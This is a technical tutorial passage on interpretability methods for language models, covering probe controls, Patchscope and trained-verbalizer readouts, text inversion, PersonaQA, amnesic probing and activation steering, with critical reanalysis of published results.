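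**A text-only classifier** gives the first reason for caution about the probe's 93% accuracy. The rule "true if it has more than ten words" uses no hidden states and is right for 900 of the 1,000 statements, only 3 points below the probe. Splitting the probe's results by whether each statement fits the rule is more informative. Suppose the probe is right for 891 of the 900 statements that fit the rule (99%), but for only 39 of the 100 that break it. It then does worse than chance on short truths and long falsehoods.

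This kind of classifier should be simple, such as one that uses only the number of words or how often each word occurs, so that it picks up only superficial differences. A large language model could sort the statements from their text because it has learned the facts, so its success would not reveal a flaw in the dataset.

**Matched pairs** remove the difference in length. For every true statement, the researcher writes a false one with the same number of words, such as "Canberra is the capital of Australia" and "Wellington is the capital of Australia". In each pair, one statement fits the length rule and the other breaks it. If the probe's success rates on these two kinds of statement stay at 99% and 39%, its accuracy on the pairs will be their average, 69%. The researcher can also add "Wellington is the capital of New Zealand" and "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand". Every word then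 occurs equally often in true and false statements, so a classifier that uses only word counts gets 50%.

A score of 69% suggests that the probe detects something besides length, but far less than the 93% score suggested. It doesn't show how much information the hidden states contain. If she trains a new probe on matched pairs and it reaches 90% on other matched pairs, the hidden states did contain the information, and the first probe relied mostly on an easier clue.

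**A new domain** is the remaining test. She takes statements about chemistry from a school quiz in which 80% of the true statements are short and 80% of the false ones are long. With the same success rates, the probe is now right in $0.2 \times 99\% + 0.8 \times 39\% = 51\%$ of cases:

| Test set | Length rule | Original probe |
|---|---|---|
| Random split | 90% | 93% |
| Matched pairs | 50% | 69% |
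| Chemistry quiz | 20% | 51% |

Testing on a new domain can expose differences that nobody thought to match. But if she had taken the chemistry statements from another encyclopedia and made up the false ones in the same way, the probe might have passed. A low score is also ambiguous, because the model may represent truth differently in chemistry. Running the text-only classifier on the new data helps resolve this. Here its accuracy fell from 90% to 20%, which is clear evidence that length was the cause.

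### Position in a chain of thought

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* shows how researchers now design controls to test a specific alternative explanation for a probe's accuracy. The study patches states from the model's reasoning into the direct-answer prompt and labels each one "recovering" if the model then answers correctly, and "failed" otherwise. For each of 25 tasks, a separate linear probe predicts this label from the state. States from early in the reasoning recover the answer more often than later ones, so a probe could score well by detecting only how far along a state is.

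The researchers trained two kinds of control probe. For the *origin control*, they drew one random label for each position and gave it to every state at that position, much as Hewitt and Liang's task gives one random label to each word. For the *within-position control*, they shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. If 30% of the states at token 12 recover the answer, 30% still have that label after the shuffle, but which states have it is now random. The best a probe can do with these shuffled labels is learn each position's success rate.

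The table gives the mean AUROC over the 25 tasks:

| Inspected model | Real labels | Origin control | Within-position control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 29 | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.552 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, layer 25 | 0.796 | 0.599 | 0.532 |

A probe that uses only position scores only slightly above chance, so position explains little of the result. The real probe beat the within-position control on every task for both models, though on Causal Judgement with Qwen it scored only 0.524, a margin of 0.04.

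The study also tested each Llama probe on the other 24 tasks. Mean AUROC fell to 0.663, and the within-position control probes scored 0.518. Part of what the probes learned therefore carries over to new tasks, and position does not explain it.

These controls leave at least one other explanation open. Each question contributes one state per position, so the states at token 12 all come from different questions. Some questions are easier than others, and a probe that detected the easy ones would also beat the within-position control. Shuffling the labels among the states of a single question would test for this.

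## What a patching readout shows, and how to check it

When an interpreter model completes "The largest city in" with "New York City", the answer can draw on the inserted state, the target prompt and the interpreter's own knowledge. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that the layers after the patch can add information, so a correct answer does not show how much of it came from the inserted state.

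### Three sources of one answer

In the New York example, the hidden state may supply only the country, while the prompt supplies the relation and the interpreter supplies the city. The readout would then show that the model has worked out which country the sentence is about, but not whether it has already retrieved the city.

The target prompt can also supply content. In placeholder contamination, for example, the interpreter describes the letter "x". A prompt can even supply the answer, as Li and colleagues found when they put wrong answers into their prompts. One source text was about New Zealand's fifty-cent coin. When they wrote in the prompt that the official currency "must be" the shekel, a trained verbalizer (an interpreter fine-tuned to answer questions about hidden states) answered that it was. When they only suggested the forint and added "but I'm not sure", the verbalizer correctly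 answered with the New Zealand dollar.

Facts stored in the interpreter are the hardest source of a readout's content to separate from the inspected state, because the interpreter is often a copy of the inspected model and stores the same facts.

### Answering from the text alone

Li and colleagues asked whether readouts convey *privileged information*, which a researcher can get from a model's internals but not from its input text or by prompting it. In their simplest test, they gave the interpreter the source text and the question without patching in any hidden states. If this text-only baseline does as well as patching, a good score on the benchmark does not require access to hidden states.

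They compared this baseline with their rerun of Patchscopes on six attribute tasks, in which Llama 3.1 8B Instruct was both inspected model and interpreter and the any-layer rule gave the Patchscope 32 attempts. The trained verbalizer was a copy of Llama that they fine-tuned with the *LatentQA* method. It received the states of all the source tokens at once and gave a single answer. The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over source layers 1 to 15 for the two methods that use hidden states:

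| Task | Text only | Patchscope | Trained verbalizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country's currency | 82 | 31 | 79 |
| Food's country | 58 | 21 | 45 |
| Player's position | 59 | 41 | 66 |
| Player's sport | 76 | 73 | 84 |
| Product's company | 67 | 32 | 67 |
| Star's constellation | 43 | 28 | 41 |
| Average | 64 | 38 | 64 |

With Ministral 8B, a model from a different developer, the averages were 68% for text only, 27% for the Patchscope and 61% for the trained verbalizer.

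The Patchscope came last despite its extra attempts, but it had only a single vector, while the text-only baseline had every word of the source text. The trained verbalizer, which had all the vectors, tied with the baseline on average. It was significantly better on the two athlete tasks and significantly worse on foods. Li and colleagues note that the text-only model often gave wordy replies that ran past the 20-token limit, so its small deficit on athletes is not good evidence that the verbalizer had privileged information.

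These results show that a high score on these six tasks does not demonstrate access to privileged information. An interpreter could earn the same score if the hidden states identified only the countries and athletes named in the text. But the text-only baseline doesn't use hidden states, so its score can't show that they lack privileged information. If the state at "States" contained New York City, the text-only model would still answer from memory, and the two methods would tie. Li and colleagues suggest that such benchmarks can show whether a state has lost information about the input. Showing that the inspected model has added information requires questions that can't be answered from the text.

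### Rebuilding the text from hidden states

A trained verbalizer does not see the source text, but it may be able to reconstruct it. Li and colleagues tested this possibility, known as text inversion, in three steps:

1. They trained a separate model on 8.8 million web passages to reproduce a passage from its hidden states at layer 15.
2. They applied this inverter to the hidden states from the attribute tasks, which it had not seen in training.
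3. They gave the reconstructed text and the question to an ordinary copy of Llama, which had no access to the hidden states.

Reconstruction from the states of all tokens was almost perfect, scoring 95 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of how many word sequences two texts share. The best inverter given a single state scored only 13. It tended to keep the sentence structure and change the names, turning "after moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" into "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005", for example.

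For a fairer comparison, the table also gives results for hidden states from layer 15 alone, inserted only at the interpreter's first layer. All figures are percentage accuracies. The single-state inverter is T5-Base, a small text-to-text model.

| Task | Patchscope, one layer pair | Text rebuilt from one state | Trained verbalizer, layer 15 | Text rebuilt from all states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country's currency | 11 | 44 | 78 | 82 |
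| Food's country | 9 | 25 | 30 | 59 |
| Player's position | 8 | 21 | 68 | 58 |
| Player's sport | 16 | 49 | 83 | 76 |
| Product's company | 7 | 39 | 66 | 68 |
| Star's constellation | 6 | 5 | 42 | 42 |

The figures in Li and colleagues' paper show exceptions to their claim that inversion always wins under these conditions. The trained verbalizer scores clearly higher on both athlete tasks, and the two single-state methods score about the same on constellations. Still, an interpreter that only reconstructed the text and answered from it could achieve most of the trained verbalizer's score.

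Inversion explains the Patchscope's results less well. With 32 attempts, one per insertion layer, the Patchscope reached 73% on sports and 41% on positions, well above the 49% and 21% from rebuilt text, though the extra attempts helped it. Rebuilt text also gives the right currency 44% of the time, which is odd given how often the inverter gets the names wrong. Li and colleagues infer that the answers may not depend on the key words. Some correct answers may be lucky guesses, since many countries have a currency called the dollar or the euro.

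In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) use inversion as the inspection method. They train a model to reconstruct the source text from a hidden state, and a separate, frozen model answers questions about the reconstruction. A researcher can read the reconstruction to see where a wrong answer came from. Compared with the strongest alternative they tested, the method recovered the gist of the text up to 17.1 percentage points more often and its details up to 9.3 points more often. It works well for checking how much of the text a state retains, but poorly for finding information that was never in the text.

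### People only the inspected model knows

To test for privileged information directly, Li and colleagues created a dataset called PersonaQA. They invented 72 people and gave each a country and a favourite food, drink, music genre, sport and board game. Other language models then wrote 250 biographies and 250 interviews for each person. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the inspected model on these texts but did not show them to the interpreter. They then ran the inspected model on "My name is x", with a person's name in place of "x", and read the hidden states with prompts such as "The favorite food of x".

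There are three versions of the dataset. In the original, the facts fit the name, so Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes cricket. The shuffled version assigns the facts to other people, and Mohammad Aziz comes from France and likes skiing. In the fantasy version, both names and facts are made up, such as Gravos Brixuna of Veloria, who plays zephyrball. A model can guess many of the original facts from the name, fewer of the shuffled ones, and none of the fantasy ones. Averaged over the six attributes, accuracy in per cent was:

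| Version | Text only | Patchscope | Trained verbalizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 15 | 23 | 33 |
| Shuffled | 1 | 12 | 4 |
| Fantasy | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The shuffled version suggests that the two methods do not extract anything the text-only baseline misses, although they seem to on the original version alone. Li and colleagues took states from the model that had learned the shuffled facts and scored the readouts against the original facts, which that model had not been taught. On countries, the trained verbalizer's accuracy rose from 3% to 94%. It had evidently decoded the name from the hidden states and predicted a country that suited it.

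The Patchscope's 12% on the shuffled version comes mostly from sports (24%) and board games (27%). To find out how much of this was luck, Li and colleagues asked an ordinary Llama the same questions 32 times each, without giving it any hidden states, and counted a question as correct if any attempt was right. It scored 19% on both, so luck could account for most of the Patchscope's score on these two attributes.

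The zeros on the fantasy version are harder to interpret. The fine-tuned model had learned many of the facts: when Li and colleagues asked it to complete sentences about these people, it scored between 50% on board games and 92% on music genres. But processing "My name is Gravos Brixuna" doesn't obviously require the model to retrieve his favourite sport, so the hidden state at his name may not have contained it. Or the state may have contained the sport, but the interpreter could not produce a word it had never seen.

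A probe can help decide between these explanations, because it doesn't depend on an interpreter's vocabulary. Li and colleagues made a larger fantasy dataset with 200 people and at most ten possible answers for each attribute. They taught all of it to the inspected model, trained logistic regression probes on the states of 160 people, and tested them on the other 40. They also taught an interpreter about some of the people, and then tried the same interpreter on an ordinary Llama that had learned nothing about them. Average accuracy over the six attributes, in per cent, was:

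| Who had learned fantasy facts | Patchscope | Trained verbalizer | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspected model and interpreter | 35 | 24 | 25 |
| Interpreter only | 37 | 27 | Not tested |

Both patched methods did slightly better when the inspected model had no information about these people, so their scores are not evidence that the methods extracted information from the model.

The probe is a little more informative. Li and colleagues think its predictions probably reflect the hidden states, since it scored between 18% and 38%, and guessing among ten equally common answers would give 10%. But 20% of 40 people is only eight people, and some answers may have been more common than others. Training the same probe on states from the ordinary Llama would have given a useful baseline. Without one, it is uncertain whether the fantasy facts were in the hidden states at all, so the interpreter may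 not be the only reason the patched methods failed.

Another of their experiments gives some evidence that privileged information can reach the readout. The source text listed a person's attributes and ended with "Their name is". The inspected model had learned the shuffled facts, and the interpreter had learned the original ones. With states from the last layers, the patched readout included part of the right name in up to 14% of cases, compared with 0% when the inspected model had also learned the original facts. The readout never included the full name. Li and colleagues point out that the inspected model was about to write the first name anyway, and that the logit lens would be a better tool for reading it.

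All these experiments use models of about 8 billion parameters, and most use factual questions about people or things. The finding most likely to apply to other models and tasks is the confound that an interpreter can answer from memory when it recognises a name. Researchers have since used PersonaQA to test newer trained interpreters, with better results.

### The same inspection, run differently

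Li and colleagues originally ran the patched prompts in parallel on separate GPUs. When they ran the updated code one prompt after another, the Patchscope's average on the six attribute tasks rose from 38% to 49%, and every task gained 6 to 14 points. They attribute the difference to non-determinism and conclude that Patchscopes are often inconsistent.

If each task were equally likely to go up or down, all six would go up together only one time in 64, so the two set-ups probably differed in some systematic way. The higher average is still below the text-only baseline's 64%, but the sports score rises to 86%, ten points above the baseline's score on that task. A change that most researchers would not think to report therefore reversed the ranking on one task.

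Four paraphrases of the target prompt, tested with states from layer 15 only, lowered accuracy by an average of 4.4 percentage points for the trained verbalizer and 1.4 for the Patchscope. The Patchscope had little room to fall, since its accuracy in this set-up was only about 10% to begin with. On one task, identifying a food's country, a single paraphrase cut accuracy by as much as 60%.

Individual readouts can change completely when the prompt is reworded. For the New Zealand coin, "The official currency of x" made the Patchscope write about the United Arab Emirates. "The national currency of x" produced the Philippines, and "What is the official currency? x" produced the Dominican Republic. Each answer is fluent and specific, so someone who had tried only one wording might have believed it.

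### Purple broccoli

In these experiments the interpreter often had only its own knowledge to rely on. In *Faithful-Patchscopes*, Gong, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the source text contradicts that knowledge. They ran a model on "Here is a purple broccoli", saved the hidden states at "broccoli", and inserted them into "The color of x is green or purple?" Attention can carry "purple" forward to "broccoli", so the saved states may contain the colour, but the interpreter associates broccoli with green.

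The test used 1,146 objects, each with the two colours that most often appear near its name in a large collection of web text. The source prompt always used the second most common colour. Each question was asked twice, with the options in both orders, because models tend to pick the first option. The *show rate* is the share of answers that give the colour from the source prompt.

To isolate the effect of the interpreter's expectations, they first asked each model about the objects without any context. They called an object biased if the model chose the usual colour in both orders. Averaged over four models, the show rate was 18.84% lower for biased objects than for others, and the drop ranged from 11.84% to 28.47%. For biased objects, ordinary patching returned the colour in the source prompt only 23% to 48% of the time, which is below the 50% expected by chance.

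Some of these failures may not come from the interpreter. The show rate counts every "green" as unfaithful, even when the state at "broccoli" never contained "purple". Gong and colleagues chose layers where the logit lens tended to favour the colour in the source, but this does not confirm that each state contained it.

They also propose a correction called BALOR. At each step of writing, the model runs a second prompt, the contrast prompt, which contains the real word instead of a patched state: "The color of broccoli is green or purple?" This prompt doesn't mention that the broccoli is purple, so its scores reflect only what the model expects. The corrected probabilities are

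$$p(y) = \mathrm{softmax}\bigl[(1+a)\,l_{\text{patched}}(y) - a\,l_{\text{contrast}}(y)\bigr]$$

where $l(y)$ is the score (or logit) that the model gives to the next token $y$, and $a$ sets the strength of the correction. Here is an example with invented numbers and $a=1$, treating green and purple as the only possible answers:

| | Green | Purple | Probability of purple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patched prompt | 3.0 | 2.4 | 35% |
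| Contrast prompt | 3.5 | 0.5 | 5% |
| Corrected | 2 × 3.0 − 3.5 = 2.5 | 2 × 2.4 − 0.5 = 4.3 | 86% |

The patched state made purple much more likely than it was without context, but another answer was still more likely. The correction amplifies that change, and any $a$ above 0.25 makes purple the answer.

On biased objects, the show rate rose from 37% to 49% for Llama 2 7B, from 39% to 72% for Llama 3.2 1B, from 23% to 56% for Llama 3 8B and from 48% to 73% for Qwen3 4B. Gong and colleagues describe the largest gain as a 33% relative improvement, but it is 33 percentage points, which more than doubles the original rate for Llama 3 8B. The correction usually helped with stereotypes about gender, culture and age too. For gender, Llama 3 8B went from 0% to 54%.

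The correction can change the answer even when the state contains no information about colour, and these two-option questions can't reveal this. Suppose the state only makes the model's prediction less confident, so that the patched scores are 2.0 for green and 1.0 for purple. With the same contrast scores as before, the corrected scores are 0.5 for green and 1.5 for purple, so purple wins although nothing in the state favoured it. In every reported test, the right answer was not the model's default, so a method that only pushed answers away from the default would also have scored well. Running "Here is a green broccoli" through the same procedure would show how often the correction turns a right answer into a wrong one.

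The results with few-shot prompts are more convincing on this point. These prompts list several objects with their colours and end with "the color of x is", without naming any options. Pushing the model away from green would not by itself make it write "purple", since it could write any other colour. On this test, ordinary patching had a show rate of 5% to 18% and the corrected version had a show rate of 48% to 70%, which suggests that the states often did contain the colour.

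The method also requires a second run at every step, and the researcher must know which word the state came from to write the contrast prompt. The results are steadier when the model adds each newly chosen token to both prompts, because otherwise the two texts diverge. A plain instruction sometimes works better. With few-shot gender prompts on Llama 2 7B, telling the model to use only evidence from the input gave a show rate of 82%, compared with 38% for BALOR.

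### Checks for a patched readout

The following checks address different ways in which an interpreter might write "New York City" for the wrong reason:

| Check | What the researcher does | What a good result rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Unpatched prompt | Runs "The largest city in x" and leaves the "x" in place | The prompt and the interpreter produce the answer by default |
| Random or mismatched state | Inserts random numbers, or a state from an unrelated text | Any inserted vector would trigger the answer |
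| Text-only baseline | Gives the interpreter the source text and the question | The text alone was enough to answer the question |
| Reworded prompts | Asks the same question in several ways | The answer depends on one choice of words |
| Repeated runs | Repeats the inspection with new random seeds and a different order of runs | The answer is an accident of one run |
| Facts the interpreter cannot know | Teaches new facts to the inspected model only | The interpreter answers from memory |

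The unpatched prompt needs the same number of attempts as the patched one, as PersonaQA's sports and board games show.

A random vector, which should have roughly the same overall magnitude as a real state, shows what happens when the researcher merely disrupts the model's computation. A mismatched state, such as one from a sentence about Japan, is a more demanding control because the researcher can also predict that the answer should change to Tokyo. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes a similar control for trained interpreters. The inspected models hide a concept, and the control uses hidden states from prompts unrelated to it, such as "What is 15 times 27?" An interpreter that still names the concept is probably guessing or making it up. Subtracting the success rate with mismatched states from the rate with real ones gives patching a rough counterpart to a probe's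 selectivity.

When the text-only baseline succeeds, the readout may still be right, but it is not evidence of privileged information. One way to get such evidence is to keep the text the same and change the inspected model. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) does this with four base models, each fine-tuned into three versions that hint at a secret word (moon, ship or snow) without saying it. The three versions of each model received the same user message. An interpreter trained only on the original base model named the secret word at 14% to 27% of token positions. As the paper points out, text inversion cannot explain why the answers differed when the text was the same.

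Rewording and repetition measure how stable an answer is, but a stable answer can still be wrong. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, compared five ways to estimate how much to trust a trained interpreter on a similar secret-word task. For free-text answers, the most reliable method was to sample twenty answers and count how many agreed. Tuning this method took only five labelled secret words. But an interpreter that associates the name Mohammad Aziz with Pakistan could answer "Pakistan" twenty times out of twenty, and agreement would then measure the strength of that association. Tuning on known cases helps only if the interpreter's associations are about as misleading in those cases as in new ones.

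Teaching facts to the inspected model but not to the interpreter is the most direct way to rule out the interpreter answering from memory, but it requires a fine-tuning run and a set of facts that nobody could guess. *Activation Oracles* also uses evaluation tasks that require information absent from the input text. Success on such a test is strong evidence that the state carried the information. If the interpreter fails, it is worth training a probe on the same states and a control probe on states from a model that never learned the facts. If the first probe succeeds and the control does not, the information was in the states and the interpreter missed it.

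## Testing whether the model uses what was read

A probe and a Patchscope may both decode New York City from the hidden state at "States", but neither changes the model's computation on the original sentence, so neither shows that the model used the city to continue that sentence.

Belinkov describes an experiment by Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, who trained models on data in which a linguistic property had the same value in every example, so knowing it could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the models' hidden states.

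A test of use has to change the state during the original run, and researchers do this in three main ways.

### Removing, steering and swapping

Whichever change the researcher makes, she first runs the model on the original prompts and records how well it does. She then runs it again with the state altered at one token and layer, lets the remaining layers run as usual, and compares the outputs.

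To remove what a probe found, she scales the probe's weight vector to length 1, which gives $\hat{w} = w/\lVert w\rVert$, and subtracts the part of the state that lies along it:

$$h' = h - (h\cdot\hat{w})\,\hat{w}$$

Take a probe with weights $(3,4)$ and no bias. The length of the vector is 5, so $\hat{w}=(0.6,\,0.8)$. For the state $h=(2,1)$, $h\cdot\hat{w}=1.2+0.8=2$, and

$$h' = (2,1) - 2\,(0.6,\,0.8) = (0.8,\,-0.6)$$

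The probe gave the old state a score of $3\times 2+4\times 1=10$ and gives the new one $2.4-2.4=0$. Every other state also scores 0 once the direction is removed, so this probe can no longer separate the classes. If the model's performance drops too, the removed direction mattered for that performance.

To steer, she instead moves the state along the direction, $h' = h + \alpha\hat{w}$. With $\alpha=-4$, the state $(2,1)$ becomes $(-0.4,\,-2.2)$, which scores $-10$, so the probe now puts it in the other class by the same margin. If the model uses the property, its output should change accordingly. Belinkov reports an early test of this kind by Giulianelli and colleagues, who trained a probe to detect whether a verb's subject was singular or plural and used the probe's gradients to adjust the states. This improved the language model's performance on sentences designed to test verb agreement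 and barely changed it on ordinary text. They concluded that probes can find features the model uses. A large $\alpha$ can also push a state far outside its normal range, in which case the output may change only because the model has stopped working properly.

The swap test is activation patching, as in the example where the state at "Japan" replaces the one at "France". It needs no probe, but it moves everything that differs between the two prompts, so they should differ as little as possible. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, used GPT-2 small and sentences of the form "When Mary and Tom went to the store, Tom gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". His paired prompts differed only in the names. He measured how strongly the model preferred the right name to the wrong one, and expressed the effect of a swap as

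$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupt}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupt}}$$

where "clean" is the run that supplies the state and "corrupt" the run that receives it. Swapping the output of a single attention head (one of several that work in parallel) in layer 9 gave a recovery of 1.02, which is the whole difference between the two runs.

A successful swap means that the state is enough to carry the difference in output, but the model might still work without it. Removing the state tests this.

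### Amnesic probing

The removal test goes back to *Amnesic Probing* (2020), by Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues. They studied BERT, which predicts words from the context on both sides, and removed linguistic properties from its states just before the layer that predicts the word. They used a procedure called *iterative nullspace projection*. They trained a linear probe, removed the directions it had found, and trained another probe on what remained. They repeated this until a new probe did no more than one point better than always guessing the most common label.

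Removing anything from a state can do damage, so they also removed the same number of random directions as a control. BERT's accuracy at predicting words was about 94% before any removal. The table gives it afterwards, in per cent:

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Words right, property removed | Words right, random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
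| Part of speech, 45 types | 585 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 264 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 133 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

The clearest contrast is between parts of speech and phrase boundaries. Probes could read both, but removing the 12 parts of speech lowered BERT's score by 32 points, compared with less than 5 for random directions. Removing phrase boundaries did not lower the score.

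The result for grammatical relations is much weaker than it looks. Removing 738 directions from a 768-dimensional BERT state leaves only 30, and the model does nearly as badly in the random control.

Elazar and colleagues conclude that high probe accuracy for a property does not imply that the model uses that property, and the phrase-boundary results support this conclusion. They also found no correlation between probe accuracy and the damage from removing a property, but six properties are too few to establish that there is none.

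The removed directions may also carry other properties that often occur with the intended one. To check, the researchers gave BERT the correct labels back as extra numbers and retrained the last layer. Accuracy returned to 97% for the 12 parts of speech but only to 74% for grammatical relations, where the removal had evidently taken out more than intended. These results slightly overstate the recovery, because adding the labels to unaltered states also raised accuracy by 3 to 4 points.

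In all these tests, BERT could see the word it had to predict. When the word was hidden, as in BERT's own training, accuracy was about 58% before anything was removed. Removing information about where phrases start lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, and removing information about where they end lowered it by 1.5, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for removing random directions. These effects are small, but they limit the conclusion that BERT does not use phrase boundaries to the easier task, where it can see the word.

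### Why a refitted probe still works

Many researchers remove only the one direction their probe found and treat the result as evidence about whether the model uses the information. Jiang (2026) objects in *Refit the Probe* that this does not remove the information. The old probe fails on the altered states, but a new probe trained on them often does as well as the old one did on the original states.

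His simplest example is a state that holds a property $y$ twice, $h=(y,y)$, with a probe that uses only the first number. Removal leaves $(0,y)$, and a new probe can still read $y$ from the second number. Performance collapses if the model's later layers rely on the first number, but doesn't change if they rely on the second. Since $y$ is still available in both cases, we can't infer from either outcome whether the model needs it.

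The example depends on the probe ignoring one of the copies. A probe with the usual penalty on large weights would spread its weight equally over two exact copies, and removing its direction would delete both. With real states, though, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* found that the probes' weights pointed in a very different direction from the difference between the two classes' average states, partly because probe weights also serve to cancel noise. For Llama 3.1 8B, the typical cosine between the two directions was about 0.30, where 1 would mean the same direction. Removing a direction at that angle leaves $\sqrt{1-0.30^2}\approx 95\%$ of the length of the difference, which a new probe can use to tell the classes apart.

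Jiang tested small four-layer models on three tasks: whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones, the result of a series of permutations, and how deeply brackets are nested. He trained each of five architectures, including transformers and Mamba (a newer kind of recurrent network), four times per task, for a total of 60 models. After he removed one direction, a refitted probe came within 0.02 of its original accuracy in 58 of them. On the bracket task, removing the direction still reduced task accuracy by close to a third. On the other two tasks, it reduced accuracy by at most 4.9%, which many researchers would have taken to mean that the models did not use the information.

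He then repeated the removal as Elazar and colleagues had done, up to 100 of the 128 directions in a state. Loss here means the share of the model's above-chance accuracy that disappears:

| Task and model | Directions removed | Refitted probe (chance) | Loss | Loss, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd or even, Mamba-2 | 66 | 51.7% (50%) | 97.2% | 0.0% |
| Permutations, Mamba-2 | 77 | 18.4% (16.7%) | 98.1% | 2.1% |
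| Odd or even, Mamba | 72 | 51.2% (50%) | 46.4% | 0.0% |
| Odd or even, LSTM | 100 | 85.9% (50%) | 96.5% | 0.0% |
| Brackets, transformer | 100 | 31.4% (9.1%) | 93.2% | 58.6% |

The first two rows show convincing removal tests. After the removal, a new probe finds almost nothing and the model fails, while removing random directions does no harm. Jiang concludes that the model relies for most of the task on representations that had seemed to play no part in the computation.

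By his own standard, not all of the results support this. The LSTM, an older recurrent network, lost nearly all of its performance while a new probe was still 86% accurate, so its failure shows only that it needed the 100 directions removed, not the information itself. In 12 of the 15 combinations of task and model, at least some runs reached the limit of 100 directions before the probe fell to chance. The average for Mamba on the odd-or-even task also does not reflect one exception. In one of its four runs, removing 23 directions reduced a new probe's accuracy to 51.4% without reducing the model's performance. Either that model did not need the information at that layer, or it held the information in a non-linear form that the procedure cannot remove.

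The information a probe reads is harder to remove from larger pretrained models. Removing 256 of the 768 directions reduced performance on the odd-or-even task by 71% in Pythia-160M and 89% in Mamba-130M, compared with less than 3% for random directions. But removal brought the probe down to chance in only 4 of the 16 tests on pretrained models.

The result also depends on which layer is tested. For nested brackets in Pythia-160M, the probe was most accurate at layer 11, but removing its direction did the most damage at layer 7. Testing only the layer where the probe is most accurate may therefore miss the layer where the model relies most on that direction.

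Refitting a probe takes one more training run and is worth doing before drawing any conclusion from a removal. A Patchscope could serve as a second check, because the interpreter's non-linear layers might detect what a linear probe misses. If the altered state still makes the interpreter write "New York City", and an unrelated state does not, the removal was incomplete.

### Reliable detectors with little influence

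A readout can be very accurate and still have little to do with the output. Munigety trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-2's hidden states for the sentences about names. This kind of network breaks each state down into many features, only some of which are active at once. Each of the ten best features perfectly detected when a particular name was the right answer (AUROC 1.00). But when he removed fifteen such features together, the model still preferred the right name in 98% of sentences.

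He concludes that the features contribute to the answer but are not necessary for it. Jiang's objection applies here too, since the fifteen features account for only 31% of the variation in the states, and the rest may well also contain the names. The model may therefore need the names even if it does not need these features.

He also reworded the sentences, for example to "it was Tom who handed a drink to". The features still detected the names, but removing one weakened the model's preference for the right name by 0.42 on average, compared with 0.89 before. These results come from one researcher and a very small model, but they suggest that a test of whether the model uses a feature should cover several wordings, even when the readout is stable.

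### Moving an answer to where the model can use it

Ghandeharioun and colleagues used patching on questions that need two steps. Vicuna 13B may correctly state that Microsoft created Visual Basic Script and that Satya Nadella runs Microsoft, yet fail to complete "The current CEO of the company that created Visual Basic Script". The researchers took the state at the end of "the company that created Visual Basic Script", inserted it at the last token of "The current CEO of", and let the model continue, so that the second step could start from the result of the first.

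Vicuna could do both steps separately for 46 of the 1,104 such questions. On those 46, it answered 19.57% correctly without help, 35.71% when the prompt began with "Let's think step by step", and 50% with the patch. That is 9 questions without help and 23 with the patch, so the patch corrected at least 14 answers. In those cases, the state apparently identified the company, but the ordinary run did not use that information. A probe for company names would probably have succeeded on the same states, but it would not have shown that the model was about to get the question wrong.

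The percentages do not compare the methods fairly. The patch counted as successful if any combination of source and insertion layer worked, and a 40-layer model has 1,600 combinations, while the other two methods had one attempt each. The step-by-step prompt also had to reach the answer within 20 tokens, which leaves little room for steps. Its score of 35.71% does not match a whole number of questions out of 46, so it may come from a different set. Ghandeharioun and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept and point out that they knew in advance where each step ended.

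It also provides little evidence of how Vicuna answered the nine questions that it got right by itself. The model may have identified Microsoft first, or it may associate Visual Basic directly with Nadella. Replacing the state that identifies the company during the ordinary run with one that identifies Apple would help distinguish these possibilities.

### Training a probe on the results of patching

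*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* combines the two methods on a much larger scale. It patches states from a model's written reasoning into the answer-only prompt for 9,120 questions. On average, 17% of the states from Llama 3.1 8B and 28% of those from Qwen 2.5 7B led to the correct answer.

Some of these successes must be luck. When a question has only two possible answers, a patch that merely disturbs the model can turn a wrong answer into a right one. Qwen's success rate was 46% on such tasks and 22% on the others. At least one of Llama's states worked for all but 350 questions, but with an average of 185 states to try per question, some could have worked by chance.

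The study's probes make the individual successes more informative because they can predict whether patching a state will work, using more than its position. Their AUROC averaged 0.84 over all tasks and was 0.88 on multi-step arithmetic, where lucky answers are rare and Llama is right only 0.4% of the time without reasoning. Patching provides labels for what each state does, which no human annotator could supply. The probe then shows whether the states that work have something in common.

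The researchers followed this with a steering test. For each question, they averaged the states that had worked ($c^+$) and those that had failed ($c^-$), and turned the last state of the answer-only prompt to point along $c^+ - 0.5\,c^-$ without changing its length. They used averages because the probes' weights varied more with the training questions and did not point along the difference between the two groups. Mean accuracy, in per cent, was:

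| Condition | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 46 | 52 |
| Written reasoning | 69 | 77 |
| Turned towards the question's own direction | 85 | 86 |
| Turned towards the question's failed states | 9 | 16 |
| Turned towards the average direction for the task | 46 | 50 |

A model could not achieve the 85% and 86% scores on new questions, because the researchers needed the written reasoning and the correct answer to build each direction. They averaged states that they already knew would produce that answer. When they trained a model to predict the direction from the question alone, accuracy was no better than with the answer-only prompt. The test does show that the output depends heavily on this direction. The average for a whole task did not help, so the direction carries something specific to the question, possibly the answer itself.

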